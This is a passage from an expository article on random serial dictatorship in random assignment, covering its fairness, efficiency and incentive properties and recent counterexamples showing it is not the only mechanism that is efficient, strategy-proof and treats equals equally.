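An agent who swaps a and b keeps her chance of c, so each entry in the last column must reappear one row down in the column to its left. This fails at the final step, where 1/3 would have to equal 1/4. Under RSD, agent 4's chance of c in the third row is 1/3, since RSD would give her b with probability 1/12 if she ranked a, b, c, d. The last entry in that row is then 1/4, which removes the contradiction, but RSD can be strategy-proof here only because it wastes that 1/12.

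Nesterov shows that other fairness conditions lead to the same impossibility when there are at least four agents. One is weak envy-freeness, under which no agent's lottery is strictly dominated by another's. Another is the equal division lower bound, which requires everyone to do at least as well as with an equal chance of every object. Some organisers use equal division. Nesterov gives the example of Japan, which sends teachers to more than 80 Japanese schools abroad without regard to the teachers' preferences.

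### Waste when agents may refuse objects

If agents may prefer getting nothing to getting some of the objects, RSD can also leave objects unused. Suppose there are three objects and four agents, each of whom would accept only two of the objects. Agent 1 wants a, then c. Agent 2 wants b, then c. Agents 3 and 4 want b, then a.

With probability 1/6, agents 1 and 2 choose before the others, in either order, so they take a and b and nobody takes c. Agent 1 would accept c, but she gets nothing if she chooses last and agent 2 does not choose first, which also has probability 1/6. An organiser could in principle use the unclaimed chance of c so that agent 1 always gets something.

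Basteck and Ehlers (2026) prove in *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment* that some waste of this kind is unavoidable. Any mechanism that satisfies the three axioms has some profile where an agent and an object she would accept are both unassigned with probability at least 1/6. With four agents or three objects, RSD never exceeds this minimum. A second measure of waste compares the unassigned share of an object with the total chance that agents who want it get nothing. Its minimum is 1/4, which RSD attains when there are three objects. Random deferred acceptance can waste less by the first measure, but it is not ex post efficient.

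### Envy-freeness

Envy-freeness requires each agent's lottery to dominate every other agent's lottery under her own ranking. RSD fails this condition with three agents. Suppose agent 1 ranks a, b, c, agent 2 ranks a, c, b and agent 3 ranks b, a, c. As the previous section showed, agent 1 then gets a, b and c with probabilities 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, and agent 3 gets them with probabilities 0, 5/6 and 1/6.

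Agents 1 and 3 both rank c last, but agent 1 is twice as likely to get it. If she values b almost as much as a, she would rather have agent 3's lottery. This can happen even under a strategy-proof mechanism. Submitting agent 3's ranking would not get her agent 3's current lottery, because the two would then compete for b.

Nesterov used the same profile to prove that with three or more agents, no mechanism is ex post efficient, strategy-proof and envy-free. Efficiency rules out a for agent 3, so envy-freeness requires agents 1 and 2 to each get a with probability 1/2. Efficiency also rules out b for agent 2, so she gets c with probability 1/2. Agents 1 and 3 both rank c last and must split the remaining probability of c equally, so agent 3 gets c with probability 1/4.

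Now let agent 3 swap a and b, so that she has the same ranking as agent 1. All three agents must get a with probability 1/3. Agents 1 and 3 share b equally, which leaves each of them with a 1/6 chance of c. But agent 3 has swapped only the two objects above c, so under strategy-proofness her chance of c should still be 1/4.

*Strategy-Proof and Envy-Free Random Assignment*, also by Basteck and Ehlers, shows how much efficiency an organiser would have to give up. Even in the easiest case, where all n agents have different favourites, a strategy-proof and envy-free mechanism that always hands out every object cannot guarantee each agent her favourite with a probability greater than 2/n. The mechanism from the previous section that lets one random agent choose and distributes the rest uniformly attains this bound. An agent gets her favourite with probability 1/n by being chosen, and with another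 1/n by receiving it when the rest are distributed.

For 100 agents who all want different rooms, the guarantee is 2%, while RSD always gives each agent her favourite. Leaving some objects unassigned can help a little. Basteck and Ehlers construct a mechanism for three agents that raises the guarantee from 2/3 to 5/6, but each agent gets nothing with probability 1/6. In most applications, removing envy is not worth that risk.

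### How much envy RSD allows

Connor, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Random Serial Dictatorship is √2-Envy-Free*, determine how large envy can get under RSD. Assuming non-negative utilities, they divide an agent's expected utility from another agent's lottery by her expected utility from her own. A mechanism's envy-ratio is the smallest number that this quotient never exceeds in any market, for any pair of agents. An envy-free mechanism has a ratio of 1.

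In the example above, suppose agent 1 values a at 1, b at almost 1 and c at 0. Her own lottery is worth about 2/3 to her and agent 3's is worth about 5/6, so the quotient is close to 5/4.

A simple argument shows that it can never exceed 2. Each order in which agent A chooses before agent B can be paired with the order in which the two swap places. In the first order, A likes her own object at least as much as B's. In the second, B chooses from the same objects that A had in the first, so A values B's choice no more than the object she chose then. Over the two orders, B's objects are therefore worth at most twice as much to A as her own.

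The exact answer is √2, about 1.41. Connor and colleagues prove the upper bound, and the lower bound comes from a family of markets that Feldman and coauthors found earlier. In these markets, agent A prefers any of the k identical copies of a to the only copy of b, but values a and b almost equally and c at nothing. Agent B prefers b to a. Another n agents want a first and c second.

Let t = k/n, and let n be large. The copies of a run out once a fraction t of the other agents have chosen. A gets something she values if she chooses before that, or if she chooses later but still before B. The total probability is t + (1 − t)²/2 = (1 + t²)/2. B gets b unless A takes it first, so B's probability of getting b is 1 − (1 − t)²/2. The quotient is therefore

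$$\frac{1+2t-t^2}{1+t^2}=1+\frac{2t(1-t)}{1+t^2}.$$

It is largest at t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. A then gets something she values with probability 0.59, and B gets b with probability 0.83.

Connor and colleagues prove that no market can be worse by fixing the order of the other agents and letting A and B swap places. B's advantage comes from orders where B chooses early and takes something other than A's favourite, and another agent takes that favourite before A's turn. The total advantage depends on how much A values the best and second-best objects left at each point in the order. They use a convexity argument to show that the worst case occurs when A values every object at either 0 or 1.

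If p is the fraction of points with at least one valuable object left that have at least two left, the quotient is at most 1 + 2p(1 − p)/(1 + p²). This is the same function as above, so its maximum is also √2. The bound still holds if the numbers of agents and objects differ.

### Group strategy-proofness

A mechanism is group-strategy-proof if no group of agents can gain by misreporting together. Every serial dictatorship has this property. If a group lies, the first member to get a different object chooses from the same objects as before, so she must be worse off. But Bade (2016) proved in *Fairness and group-strategyproofness clash in assignment problems* that no group-strategy-proof and ex post efficient mechanism treats equals equally.

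With three agents, this follows from the 2001 theorem, because RSD is the only candidate and a pair of agents can manipulate it. In the example on ex ante efficiency, all three agents rank a, b, c. Suppose agent 1, who cares little about b, reports a, c, b, while agent 2, who likes b almost as much as a, reports b, a, c. Agent 3 tells the truth. Agent 1 then gets a and c with probability 1/2 each, which raises her expected utility from 0.37 to 0.50. Agent 2 gets b with probability 5/6 and c with probability 1/6, which raises hers from 0.63 to 0.75, although neither agent would gain by lying alone.

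In the four-agent example of ordinal inefficiency, all the agents can gain by misreporting together, whatever their utilities. If agents 1 and 2 report a, c, b, d and agents 3 and 4 report b, d, a, c, the two pairs no longer compete for the same objects. RSD then gives every agent her best and third-best objects with probability 1/2 each, which is the improvement shown in the earlier table.

For deterministic mechanisms, strategy-proofness and non-bossiness together imply group-strategy-proofness. Bade shows that RSD, which is strategy-proof, is also non-bossy. But RSD is not group-strategy-proof, because agents can jointly misreport their preferences to trade chances across different orders.

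Some of these gains may depend on particular utilities, but Zhang (2019), in *Efficient and fair assignment mechanisms are strongly group manipulable*, finds gains that do not. If a mechanism satisfies ex post efficiency, equal treatment and two further fairness conditions, then at some profile a group can misreport so that every member gets a strictly dominating lottery. Zhang (2020), in *When are efficient and fair assignment mechanisms group strategy-proof?*, finds that the impossibility results also hold for restricted sets of preferences, unless agents largely agree on how to sort the objects into tiers.

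### Inefficiency in large markets

Manea proved that, with one copy of each object, the fraction of profiles at which RSD is ordinally efficient tends to zero as the market grows. Suppose every object goes, in at least one efficient assignment, to an agent who prefers another object most. RSD then gives that agent a chance of getting the object. If we start with any object, move to that agent's favourite and repeat, we eventually form a cycle because there are finitely many objects, and this cycle means RSD is not ordinally efficient. The condition is very likely to hold in a large market, because a typical object has many agents who rank it high but not first, and one of them is very likely to get it in some order. The result still holds if some objects are more popular than others, as long as the differences in popularity stay bounded.

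Che and Kojima (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Probabilistic Serial and Random Priority Mechanisms*, showed that RSD and the probabilistic serial mechanism, which is always ordinally efficient, give nearly the same lotteries when the number of object types is fixed and the number of copies of each grows large. The inefficiency of RSD therefore disappears in the limit.

The two results are consistent. They concern different kinds of growth, and Manea asks whether any improvement exists, while Che and Kojima ask how large it can be. We can see the difference by adding copies to the four-agent example. Suppose there are q copies of each object and 4q agents, half with each ranking. The first 2q agents to choose take all the copies of a and b. If too many of them prefer a, the excess have to take b, and vice versa. This excess grows only with the square root of the market, so each agent's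 chance of being affected falls:

| Copies of each object | Agents | Chance of getting second choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8.3% |
| 10 | 40 | 3.1% |
| 100 | 400 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.3% |

The chance of getting the worst object is the same. An ordinally efficient assignment would reduce both chances to zero at every size, so RSD is never ordinally efficient at this profile, but the possible gain becomes very small.

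Manea also studied markets with many copies of each object and found that some inefficiency usually remains. Suppose there are ten types of object in equal supply, each s times as popular as the next. As the number of copies grows, the probability that RSD is ordinally efficient tends to zero if s is at most 8, and to one only if s is above about 9. If the organiser matches the supply of each object to its expected popularity, the probability still tends to zero, even though almost everyone gets her favourite.

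School places fit Che and Kojima's assumptions better than dormitory rooms, which may all be different. Even with school places, small inefficiencies can affect many people. Manea cites Pathak's finding that in New York City the probabilistic serial mechanism gave about 50% of students a dominating lottery, while RSD did so for about 6%. Most of these gains must have been small, because the two mechanisms had such similar overall results.

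Che and Tercieux (2018) show in *Payoff equivalence of efficient mechanisms in large matching markets* that all Pareto efficient mechanisms produce roughly the same distribution of utilities in large markets when agents' preferences are randomly drawn and partly shared, partly individual. This is another reason not to worry too much about the choice of mechanism.

Pycia and Troyan point out that ex ante inefficiency does not disappear in this way. In the example where everyone ranks a, b, c but agents differ in how much they value b, adding copies of the objects and agents still leaves every agent with a 1/3 chance each of a, b and c, so the gains from trading chances are as large with 3,000 agents as with three.

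The 2001 impossibility for ordinal efficiency, however, does not carry over to the large-market limit. Liu and Pycia, in *Ordinal Efficiency, Fairness, and Incentives*, show that ex post and ordinal efficiency coincide in the limit, and that uniform randomisation over any efficient deterministic mechanism becomes ordinally efficient. They also prove that, if each agent is small relative to the market, every asymptotically ordinally efficient, strategy-proof mechanism that treats equals equally gives agents the same lotteries as RSD in the limit.

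## 2014 to 2025: the search for a proof and the counterexample

No mechanism satisfies the stronger versions of the axioms, but that does not settle whether a mechanism other than RSD satisfies the original three. The first such mechanism appeared in 2014, for markets where agents may refuse objects. For balanced markets where agents accept every object, economists kept looking, partly by computer, for a proof that only RSD satisfies the three axioms, until Basteck and Ehlers found a counterexample.

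### A better mechanism when agents may refuse objects

One mechanism dominates another if, at every profile, it gives every agent a lottery at least as good by stochastic dominance and, at some profile, gives some agent a better one. Erdil (2014), in *Strategy-proof stochastic assignment*, proved that some strategy-proof mechanism dominates RSD when agents may prefer receiving nothing to receiving some of the objects. According to Ben Zaquen and Holzman, his work also showed that RSD is not the only mechanism with the three properties in such markets.

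A small example, adapted from a mechanism by Ben Zaquen and Holzman, shows how such an improvement can work. There are four agents and three objects, a, b and e. Agent 1 wants a, then b. Agent 2 wants e, then a. Agent 3 wants e, then b. Agent 4 wants only e.

Under RSD, agent 1 gets a with probability 3/4, b with probability 1/6 and nothing with probability 1/12. She gets nothing in the orders 4, 2, 3, 1 and 4, 3, 2, 1, where agent 4 takes e and agents 2 and 3 fall back on a and b. In five other orders, agent 3 takes e, agent 1 takes a, and nobody uses b. The first two rows of this table show one order of each kind:

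| Order | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Objects used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 3, 1 | nothing | a | b | e | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2, 4 | a | nothing | e | nothing | 2 |
| 3, 2, 1, 4 | b | a | e | nothing | 3 |
| 4, 1, 2, 3 | a | nothing | b | e | 3 |

Suppose the organiser takes probability 1/12 from each of the first two assignments and adds it to each of the last two. Agents 2, 3 and 4 keep the same chances of every object. Agent 1 now gets a with probability 3/4 and b with probability 1/4, so she always receives an object. Each of the four assignments results from some order of choice, so the new lottery is still ex post efficient.

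To keep the mechanism strategy-proof, the organiser must make a similar change whenever agent 1 accepts both a and b and the others report as above. The extra 1/12 goes to whichever of a and b she ranks lower. The organiser uses RSD at every other profile.

Agents 2, 3 and 4 cannot gain by lying, because their chances are always the same as under RSD. If agent 1 ranks b above a, her chance of a falls from 3/4 to 1/4. If she leaves b off her list, she loses her chance of b and gets nothing in return. If she does not want b, adding it to her list only gets her an object she would refuse. The organiser can apply the rule to whichever agents submit these reports, so the mechanism is also anonymous. It satisfies the three axioms and dominates RSD.

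Basteck and Ehlers construct mechanisms that satisfy the axioms but do not improve on RSD. These mechanisms can leave an agent and an object she wants both unassigned with probability 5/24. Under RSD, this probability never exceeds 1/6 with four agents or three objects.

### Why an improvement has to hand out more objects

According to *Strategy-proof stochastic assignment*, a strategy-proof improvement cannot come from merely reshuffling objects. It has to assign more of them.

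To see why, suppose an agent cuts her list after her k-th object, so that she now ranks getting nothing above every later object. She can do this by moving "nothing" up her ranking one place at a time. Under a strategy-proof mechanism, none of these swaps affects her chances of getting her top k objects. So her chance of getting one of her top k objects with the full list equals her chance of getting any object with the short list.

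If one strategy-proof mechanism dominates another, then at some profile and for some k, it gives an agent a higher chance of getting one of her k best objects. If she lists only those k objects instead, her chance of getting any object must also be higher under the dominating mechanism. No other agent's chance of getting an object is lower, so the dominating mechanism assigns more objects on average at this new profile.

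Even an unused object does not always allow an improvement. In the example of waste from the previous section, agent 1 wants a, then c, agent 2 wants b, then c, and agents 3 and 4 want b, then a. Agent 1 gets nothing with probability 1/6, and c goes unused with the same probability. If she ranked c above a instead, RSD would always hand out all three objects, so no mechanism could raise her chance of getting an object without lowering someone else's. Under a strategy-proof mechanism, swapping a and c cannot change her chance of getting nothing, so any such mechanism that dominates RSD must leave that chance at 1/6 at the original profile too.

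Erdil's abstract also covers deferred acceptance with random tie-breaking, which is RSD when all schools share one lottery order and have no other priorities. Basteck and Ehlers point out that the improvement carries over to separate lotteries at each school. These lotteries sometimes all produce the same order (with probability 1/576 for four agents and three objects), and the organiser can use the better mechanism in place of RSD in just those cases. By contrast, if the tie-breaking orders are fixed in advance, no deterministic strategy-proof mechanism dominates deferred acceptance.

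For balanced markets where agents accept every object, Erdil's result neither refuted the conjecture nor helped to prove it. Every efficient assignment in these markets gives each agent an object, so none are left to hand out. Agents also cannot shorten their lists of acceptable objects, so the argument that rules out reshuffling no longer applies.

### The difficulty of computing RSD

A natural next step was to check small markets by computer. With only a few agents, the probabilities under RSD are easy to find by going through all the orders, but the number of orders grows from 24 for four agents and 120 for five to about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> for 20.

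Cleverer methods do not remove this problem in general, because deciding whether an agent can get a given object under RSD is NP-complete. Brandt and colleagues credit this result to Aziz and coauthors in 2013 and to Saban and Sethuraman in 2015. It is quick to check whether the agent gets the object under a proposed order, but finding such an order, or showing that none exists, is as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

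An organiser who needs only approximate probabilities can draw a few thousand random orders and count how often each agent gets each object. But sampling cannot distinguish an object that an agent never gets from one that she gets in a single order out of billions. Proofs of uniqueness need this distinction because they start from the probabilities that efficiency forces to be zero. The hardness result makes it unlikely that a general proof could rely on a simple formula for RSD's probabilities, but it does not rule out a general proof.

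With four or five agents, the main difficulty is the number of preference profiles. Ben Zaquen and Holzman report that Sandomirskiy confirmed the conjecture for four agents and four objects with a computer-assisted analysis, and that others verified it by computer but did not publish their work.

### The conjecture as a system of linear equations

Brandt and colleagues looked for a method that would work for any fixed number of agents n in a balanced market. They treat each probability as an unknown, with one unknown for every combination of a profile, an agent and an object:

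| Agents | Profiles | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 216 | 1,944 |
| 4 | 331,776 | 5,308,416 |
| 5 | 24,883,200,000 | 622,080,000,000 |

In general there are n² · (n!)<sup>n</sup> unknowns. Each must satisfy equations of four kinds:

- At every profile, each agent's probabilities sum to 1, and so do each object's.
- If no order of choice gives an agent a certain object, her probability of getting it is zero.
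- If an agent swaps two neighbouring objects, her probabilities for all other objects stay the same.
- Two agents with the same ranking have the same probabilities.

The equations are weaker than the three axioms because they leave out the inequality in the swap conditions for strategy-proofness and replace ex post efficiency with support efficiency. They would therefore allow the four-agent matrix from the first section, which no lottery over efficient assignments can produce.

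Support efficiency needs no unknowns beyond the probabilities. To express full ex post efficiency, Brandt and colleagues would have needed an unknown weight for each order of the agents at each profile. For five agents, that means 120 unknowns per profile instead of 25. The weights would also have brought back inequalities, because they cannot be negative.

RSD solves the equations. It is the only solution exactly when the coefficient matrix has rank n² · (n!)<sup>n</sup>, meaning there are as many independent equations as unknowns. In that case the conjecture is true for n agents, because every mechanism that satisfies the three axioms also solves the equations.

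If the rank is lower, there is another solution, though some of its entries may be negative. Brandt and colleagues remove the negative entries by mixing a small enough share of this solution with RSD, which works because the solution is zero wherever RSD is zero. The mixture satisfies the weakened axioms but may violate the original ones. Full rank would therefore prove the conjecture for n agents, but a lower rank would not refute it.

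### The claim for five agents

Standard methods for finding the rank of a matrix would have been hard to apply with so many unknowns, and rounding errors could have made the result wrong. Brandt and colleagues instead wrote a program that works out the probabilities one at a time, much as the proof for three agents does.

The program starts from a profile where all agents have the same ranking, so every probability is 1/n. It uses the swap equations to carry known probabilities over to neighbouring profiles. At each profile it reaches, the program looks for unknown probabilities that it can now calculate. If only one of an agent's probabilities is missing, it is 1 minus the sum of the others. If the agents whose chances of an object are still unknown all have the same ranking, they must share the remaining probability equally. The program records the new values and moves on to the profile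 that has gained the most known probabilities since its last visit.

It often has to return to the same profile several times. To save work, it treats profiles as the same if they differ only in the names of the agents and objects. For five agents, this combines up to 14,400 profiles into one.

Brandt and colleagues announced that the program had confirmed full rank for up to five agents. This was correct for four agents, as a later proof without a computer confirmed, but false for five. The mechanisms that Basteck and Ehlers found also solve the equations for five agents, so the rank must be below 622,080,000,000.

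Brandt and colleagues also found by computer that the conjecture fails if agents can submit only rankings from a restricted set that Chang and Chun introduced in 2017. Uniqueness therefore depends on which rankings agents can report, because each additional ranking provides more swaps that connect one profile to another.

### The counterexample

In the discussion paper *On the constrained efficiency of strategy-proof random assignment*, Basteck and Ehlers (2023) first asked a different question, whether a mechanism with good incentives could dominate RSD. Its abstract does not mention uniqueness. The 2025 *Econometrica* version, *On constrained efficiency of strategy proof random assignment*, also refutes the conjecture, with counterexamples for every market with at least five agents and at least five objects, balanced or not.

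The idea is to write RSD as the symmetrisation of another efficient and strategy-proof mechanism, change that mechanism slightly at a few profiles, and symmetrise again. The version below builds on Ben Zaquen and Holzman's four-agent adaptation of the construction.

In the starting mechanism, agents 1 to 4 choose first, in random order, and then the remaining agents choose, also in random order. This favours the first four, but assigning the agents to roles uniformly at random makes every order equally likely, which gives RSD.

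The change applies only at profiles with the following pattern:

- Agent 1's two favourites are a and b, in either order, if we ignore e.
- Agent 2's ranking begins e, a, c.
- Agent 3's ranking begins e, b, c.
- Agent 4's ranking begins e, d, c.

The other agents can have any rankings. Suppose there are five agents and five objects, and agent 1 ranks them a, b, c, d, e. Each order of the first four agents normally has probability 1/24. The altered mechanism never uses two of these orders and gives two others double the usual probability:

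| Order | New probability | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Left for agent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 3, 1 | 0 | c | a | b | e | d |
| 3, 1, 2, 4 | 0 | a | c | e | d | b |
| 3, 2, 1, 4 | 1/12 | b | a | e | d | c |
| 4, 1, 2, 3 | 1/12 | a | c | b | e | d |

These are the same four orders as in the example where agents could refuse objects, in which agent 1 got b instead of nothing. Here she gets b instead of c, and agent 5 gets c instead of b, each with probability 1/24. The chances of agents 2, 3 and 4 do not change. If agent 1 prefers b to a, agents 2 and 3 exchange places in all four orders, and agent 1 gets a instead of b.

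The altered mechanism is ex post efficient because it still only draws orders of choice. It is also strategy-proof. Agents 2, 3 and 4 have the same chances as under the starting mechanism, whatever anyone reports. Agent 5 chooses last and cannot influence the order. That leaves agent 1, and it is enough to check what happens when she swaps neighbouring objects. Suppose the others' reports fit the pattern. The table leaves out e, which she ranks last in all four reports:

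| Agent 1's report | Chance of a | Chance of b | Chance of c | Chance of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d (the truth) | 3/4 | 5/24 | 1/24 | 0 |
| b, a, c, d | 5/24 | 3/4 | 1/24 | 0 |
| a, b, d, c | 3/4 | 5/24 | 0 | 1/24 |
| a, c, b, d | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

Each lie affects only her chances of the two objects she swaps, and it moves probability from the better one to the worse one. The alteration creates a small incentive to swap a and b, because the extra 1/24 goes to whichever she ranks lower. But under the starting mechanism, this swap would already move probability 7/12 from a to b, so the extra 1/24 makes lying slightly less harmful to her but not worthwhile. The inequality in the swap conditions allows this change, which is why the new mechanism can differ from RSD without violating strategy-proofness.

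### From the altered mechanism to a rival of RSD

The altered mechanism still favours the first four agents, so the last step is to draw the roles at random again. This makes the mechanism anonymous and keeps it ex post efficient and strategy-proof. We still have to check that the alteration does not cancel out.

Suppose agents 1 to 4 have the rankings just described, and agent 5 ranks c, a, b, d, e. Only agents 2, 3 and 4 rank e first, so they must play the roles of agents 2, 3 and 4, and their second choices determine who plays which. Agent 5 cannot play the role of agent 1, because her favourite is c. The profile therefore fits the pattern only if all five agents play the roles with their own numbers, which has probability 1/120. Otherwise, the lottery is not altered. Agent 1's chance of b is therefore 1/2880 higher than under RSD, and her chance of c is 1/2880 lower. Agent 5's chances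 undergo the opposite changes.

This refutes the conjecture even if anonymity replaces equal treatment of equals. Ben Zaquen and Holzman note that Basteck and Ehlers's mechanism is also neutral. To make the version above neutral, the organiser can also draw the names of the objects at random. The profile then fits the pattern in two of 14,400 cases, since a and b can exchange names if agents 2 and 3 exchange roles. Agent 1 gains in both cases, so her chance of getting b is still higher than under RSD, though only by 1/172,800.

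Any mixture of RSD and the new mechanism also satisfies the three axioms, so infinitely many mechanisms other than RSD satisfy them. In this example, the new mechanism differs from RSD by far too little for any applicant to notice, but any difference is enough to refute the conjecture.

### Who gains from the change

At the profile above, both affected agents gain. Agent 1 prefers b to c, agent 5 prefers c to b, and under RSD they could both gain by trading some of their probabilities of receiving these objects. The new mechanism carries out a small part of this trade.

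At other profiles, agent 5 loses. If she ranked b first and c second, the exchange would still take place, and she would get b slightly less often and c slightly more often. The new mechanism therefore differs from RSD without dominating it.

Making the exchange only when agent 5 also gains would violate strategy-proofness. Suppose agent 5 ranks a first, c second and b third. She gains by giving up b for c, but loses by giving up a for c. The exchange would then take place only if agent 1 ranked a above b, because agent 1 receives b only in that case. Agent 1 could therefore change her chance of c just by swapping a and b in her ranking, which strategy-proofness does not allow.

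Ben Zaquen and Holzman list as an open question whether some mechanism that satisfies the three axioms dominates RSD in balanced markets with five or more agents.

### Bounded invariance

Basteck and Ehlers partly answer that question using an additional axiom called bounded invariance. It requires that if an agent changes her ranking only below some object h, every agent's chance of getting h stays the same.

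RSD satisfies this axiom. In any order of choice, the agent's new ranking affects what she takes only if earlier agents have already taken h and everything she ranks above it. Otherwise, she takes the same object as before and leaves the same objects for the agents after her.

The new mechanism for five agents violates bounded invariance. Suppose agent 1 ranks b above a, so that the exchange raises her chance of getting a and lowers agent 5's. If agent 2 swaps c and d in a ranking that begins e, a, c, d, the profile no longer fits the pattern and the exchange stops. Agent 2 has changed her ranking only below a, but agents 1 and 5 now have different chances of getting a.

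According to *On constrained efficiency of strategy proof random assignment*, no strategy-proof, boundedly invariant mechanism Pareto dominates RSD. The theorem applies to markets where every agent receives an object, which requires at least as many objects as agents. It also covers mechanisms that do not treat equals equally, so giving up fairness would not allow such a mechanism to dominate RSD.

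### Why bounded invariance prevents an improvement

The four-agent example of ordinal inefficiency shows how the axiom can block a trade. Agents 1 and 2 rank the objects a, b, c, d, and agents 3 and 4 rank them b, a, d, c. Under RSD, each agent gets her favourite with probability 5/12 and her second choice with probability 1/12. Agents 1 and 2 would like to trade their chances of b for agents 3 and 4's chances of a.

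Suppose a strategy-proof and boundedly invariant mechanism dominates RSD and gives agent 1 a higher chance of *a*. Agent 2's chance of *a* cannot be lower than under RSD, because *a* is her favourite. The combined chance of *a* for agents 3 and 4 must therefore be lower than the 1/6 they have under RSD.

Now let agents 1 and 2 move b to the bottom of their rankings, so that both report a, c, d, b. This changes their rankings only below a, so by bounded invariance everyone's chance of getting a stays the same, both under the supposed mechanism and under RSD. Agents 3 and 4 therefore still have a lower combined chance of getting a than under RSD.

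But at the new profile, RSD always gives b to whichever of agents 3 and 4 chooses first. Each of them therefore gets b with probability 1/2, and agents 1 and 2 have no chances of b to trade. A mechanism that dominates RSD must give agents 3 and 4 at least the same chance of b, their favourite, and it cannot give either of them more because there is only one b. Each of them must also be at least as likely as under RSD to get one of her two best objects, b and a. Since their chances of b are the same, their chances of a cannot be lower than under RSD, which contradicts the previous step.

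The trade requires agents 1 and 2 to give up some chance of b for a greater chance of a. Under bounded invariance, their chances of a cannot depend on whether they have any chance of b to give up.

Basteck and Ehlers prove more generally that if a mechanism is ex post efficient, strategy-proof and boundedly invariant, no other strategy-proof and boundedly invariant mechanism dominates it. Because this holds for every such mechanism, not only RSD, it does not restore RSD's uniqueness. They left open whether adding bounded invariance to the three axioms would make RSD unique.

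## 2026: the market sizes for which the three axioms determine RSD

The 2025 counterexample covers markets with at least five agents and at least five objects. Ben Zaquen and Holzman worked out what happens at every other size, assuming that agents prefer any object to receiving nothing:

| | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects | 5 or more objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents | RSD only | RSD only | RSD only | RSD only |
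| 3 agents | RSD only | RSD only | RSD only | RSD only |
| 4 agents | Others exist | Others exist | RSD only | Others exist |
| 5 or more agents | Others exist | Others exist | Others exist | Others exist |

Four is the only number of agents for which the number of objects affects whether the three axioms determine RSD. This helps explain why a proof by hand for the market with four agents and four objects took so long to find.

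With two agents, RSD is the only rule that satisfies the three axioms. In any efficient assignment, each agent gets one of her two favourite objects. If their favourites differ, both get their favourite. If they share a favourite, the axioms give it to each with probability 1/2, and the other agent gets her second choice. With three agents and at least three objects, the proof by adjacent swaps from the 2001 case still works, because no agent gets an object below her third choice.

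### The smallest counterexample: four agents and two objects

Suppose four agents compete for two objects, a and b. Agents 1 and 2 prefer a, and agents 3 and 4 prefer b. Under RSD, agent 1 gets a if she chooses first, or if she chooses second after agent 3 or 4, which has total probability 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12. She gets b if she chooses second after agent 2, which has probability 1/12. Each of the other agents also gets their favourite with probability 5/12 and the other object with probability 1/12.

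When agents 1 and 2 prefer a and agents 3 and 4 prefer b, a rival mechanism randomly draws one of agents 1 and 2 to receive a, and one of agents 3 and 4 to receive b. Each agent then gets her favourite with probability 1/2 and never gets the other object. The mechanism applies the same rule at all six profiles where two agents prefer each object, and agrees with RSD at the other ten.

It satisfies equal treatment because each draw gives both agents the same chance. It is ex post efficient because whoever receives an object receives her favourite, so nobody wants to trade.

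For strategy-proofness, we only need to check reports that lead into or out of an even split. If agent 1 claims to prefer b, three agents rank b first and one ranks a first, and the rival follows RSD:

| Agent 1's report | Chance of a | Chance of b | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| a first, under RSD | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/2 |
| a first, under the rival | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| b first, under either | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

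Whether agent 1 truly prefers a or b, reporting the other subtracts 1/3 from her probability of getting the one she prefers under the rival, compared with 1/4 under RSD. The rival therefore gives her a stronger reason to tell the truth. By symmetry, the same holds for the other agents.

This counterexample changes an agent's chance of getting her favourite by more than eight percentage points, while the five-agent one changes probabilities by tiny amounts.

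### All the mechanisms for two objects

For two objects, Ben Zaquen and Holzman describe every mechanism that satisfies the axioms. They first show that each of the n agents receives some object with probability 2/n, whatever the agents report. If all rankings are the same, this follows from equal treatment, because efficiency requires the mechanism to hand out both objects. An agent can change her ranking only by swapping a and b, which cannot affect her chance of receiving nothing. They extend the result to every profile by changing the rankings one at a time and applying equal treatment to the agents who have not changed theirs.

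This already prevents an organiser from guaranteeing an object to the only agent who prefers it. If nine of ten agents prefer a and one prefers b, the one who prefers b can get it with probability only 2/10. If the mechanism gave her a better chance, the others could claim to prefer b and improve their chances of receiving something.

Let R be the set of agents who prefer a, and let φ(R) be the probability that each member of R gets a. Her chance of b is then 2/n − φ(R), and equal treatment determines the lotteries of the agents outside R. The function φ therefore describes the whole mechanism. It must satisfy

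$$\frac1n\;\le\;\varphi(R)\;\le\;\min\left\{\frac2n,\frac1{|R|}\right\}.$$

The upper bound holds because an agent's total chance of an object is 2/n and there is only one a to share. Efficiency gives the lower bound. If a member of R gets b, another member must get a, because otherwise the holders of a and b would swap. So the members' total chance of b cannot exceed their total chance of a.

The axioms also fix φ(R) in two other cases. If only one agent prefers a, she never gets b, so φ(R) = 2/n. If only one agent prefers b, she never gets a, so the others share a and φ(R) = 1/(n − 1).

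Every function φ that meets these conditions gives a mechanism that satisfies the axioms. The mechanism is strategy-proof because an agent who ranks *a* first gets *a* with probability at least 1/n, while an agent who ranks *b* first gets *a* with probability at most 1/n. Her report does not affect her total chance of getting an object, so she does best by ranking her true favourite first.

To see that the mechanism is ex post efficient, we can write it as a lottery over three kinds of assignment. In each case, the mechanism draws the recipients at random from the relevant groups:

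- both objects go to members of R, with probability |R|(2/n − φ(R));
- both go to agents outside R, with probability 1 − |R|φ(R);
- one member of R gets a and one agent outside R gets b, with the remaining probability.

The bounds keep these probabilities from being negative, and all three kinds of assignment are efficient.

RSD corresponds to

$$\varphi_{\mathrm{RSD}}(R)=\frac1n+\frac{n-|R|}{n(n-1)}.$$

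The first term is the chance that an agent chooses first, and the second is the chance that she chooses second after someone who prefers b. With four agents split evenly, the axioms allow any value from 1/4 to 1/2, and RSD gives 5/12. At the lower end, a coin toss gives both objects to agents 1 and 2 or both to agents 3 and 4. This is worse for everyone than RSD but still satisfies the axioms.

With two or three agents, the conditions fix every value of φ, so only RSD remains. With four or more, φ(R) can vary for every set R that contains at least two agents and leaves out at least two. There are 2<sup>n</sup> − 2n − 2 such sets, and the organiser can choose the value for each one independently. Anonymity requires sets of the same size to have the same value, which leaves n − 3 free values. Neutrality also links each set to its complement and leaves about half as many:

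| Agents | Free values under the three axioms | With anonymity | With anonymity and neutrality |
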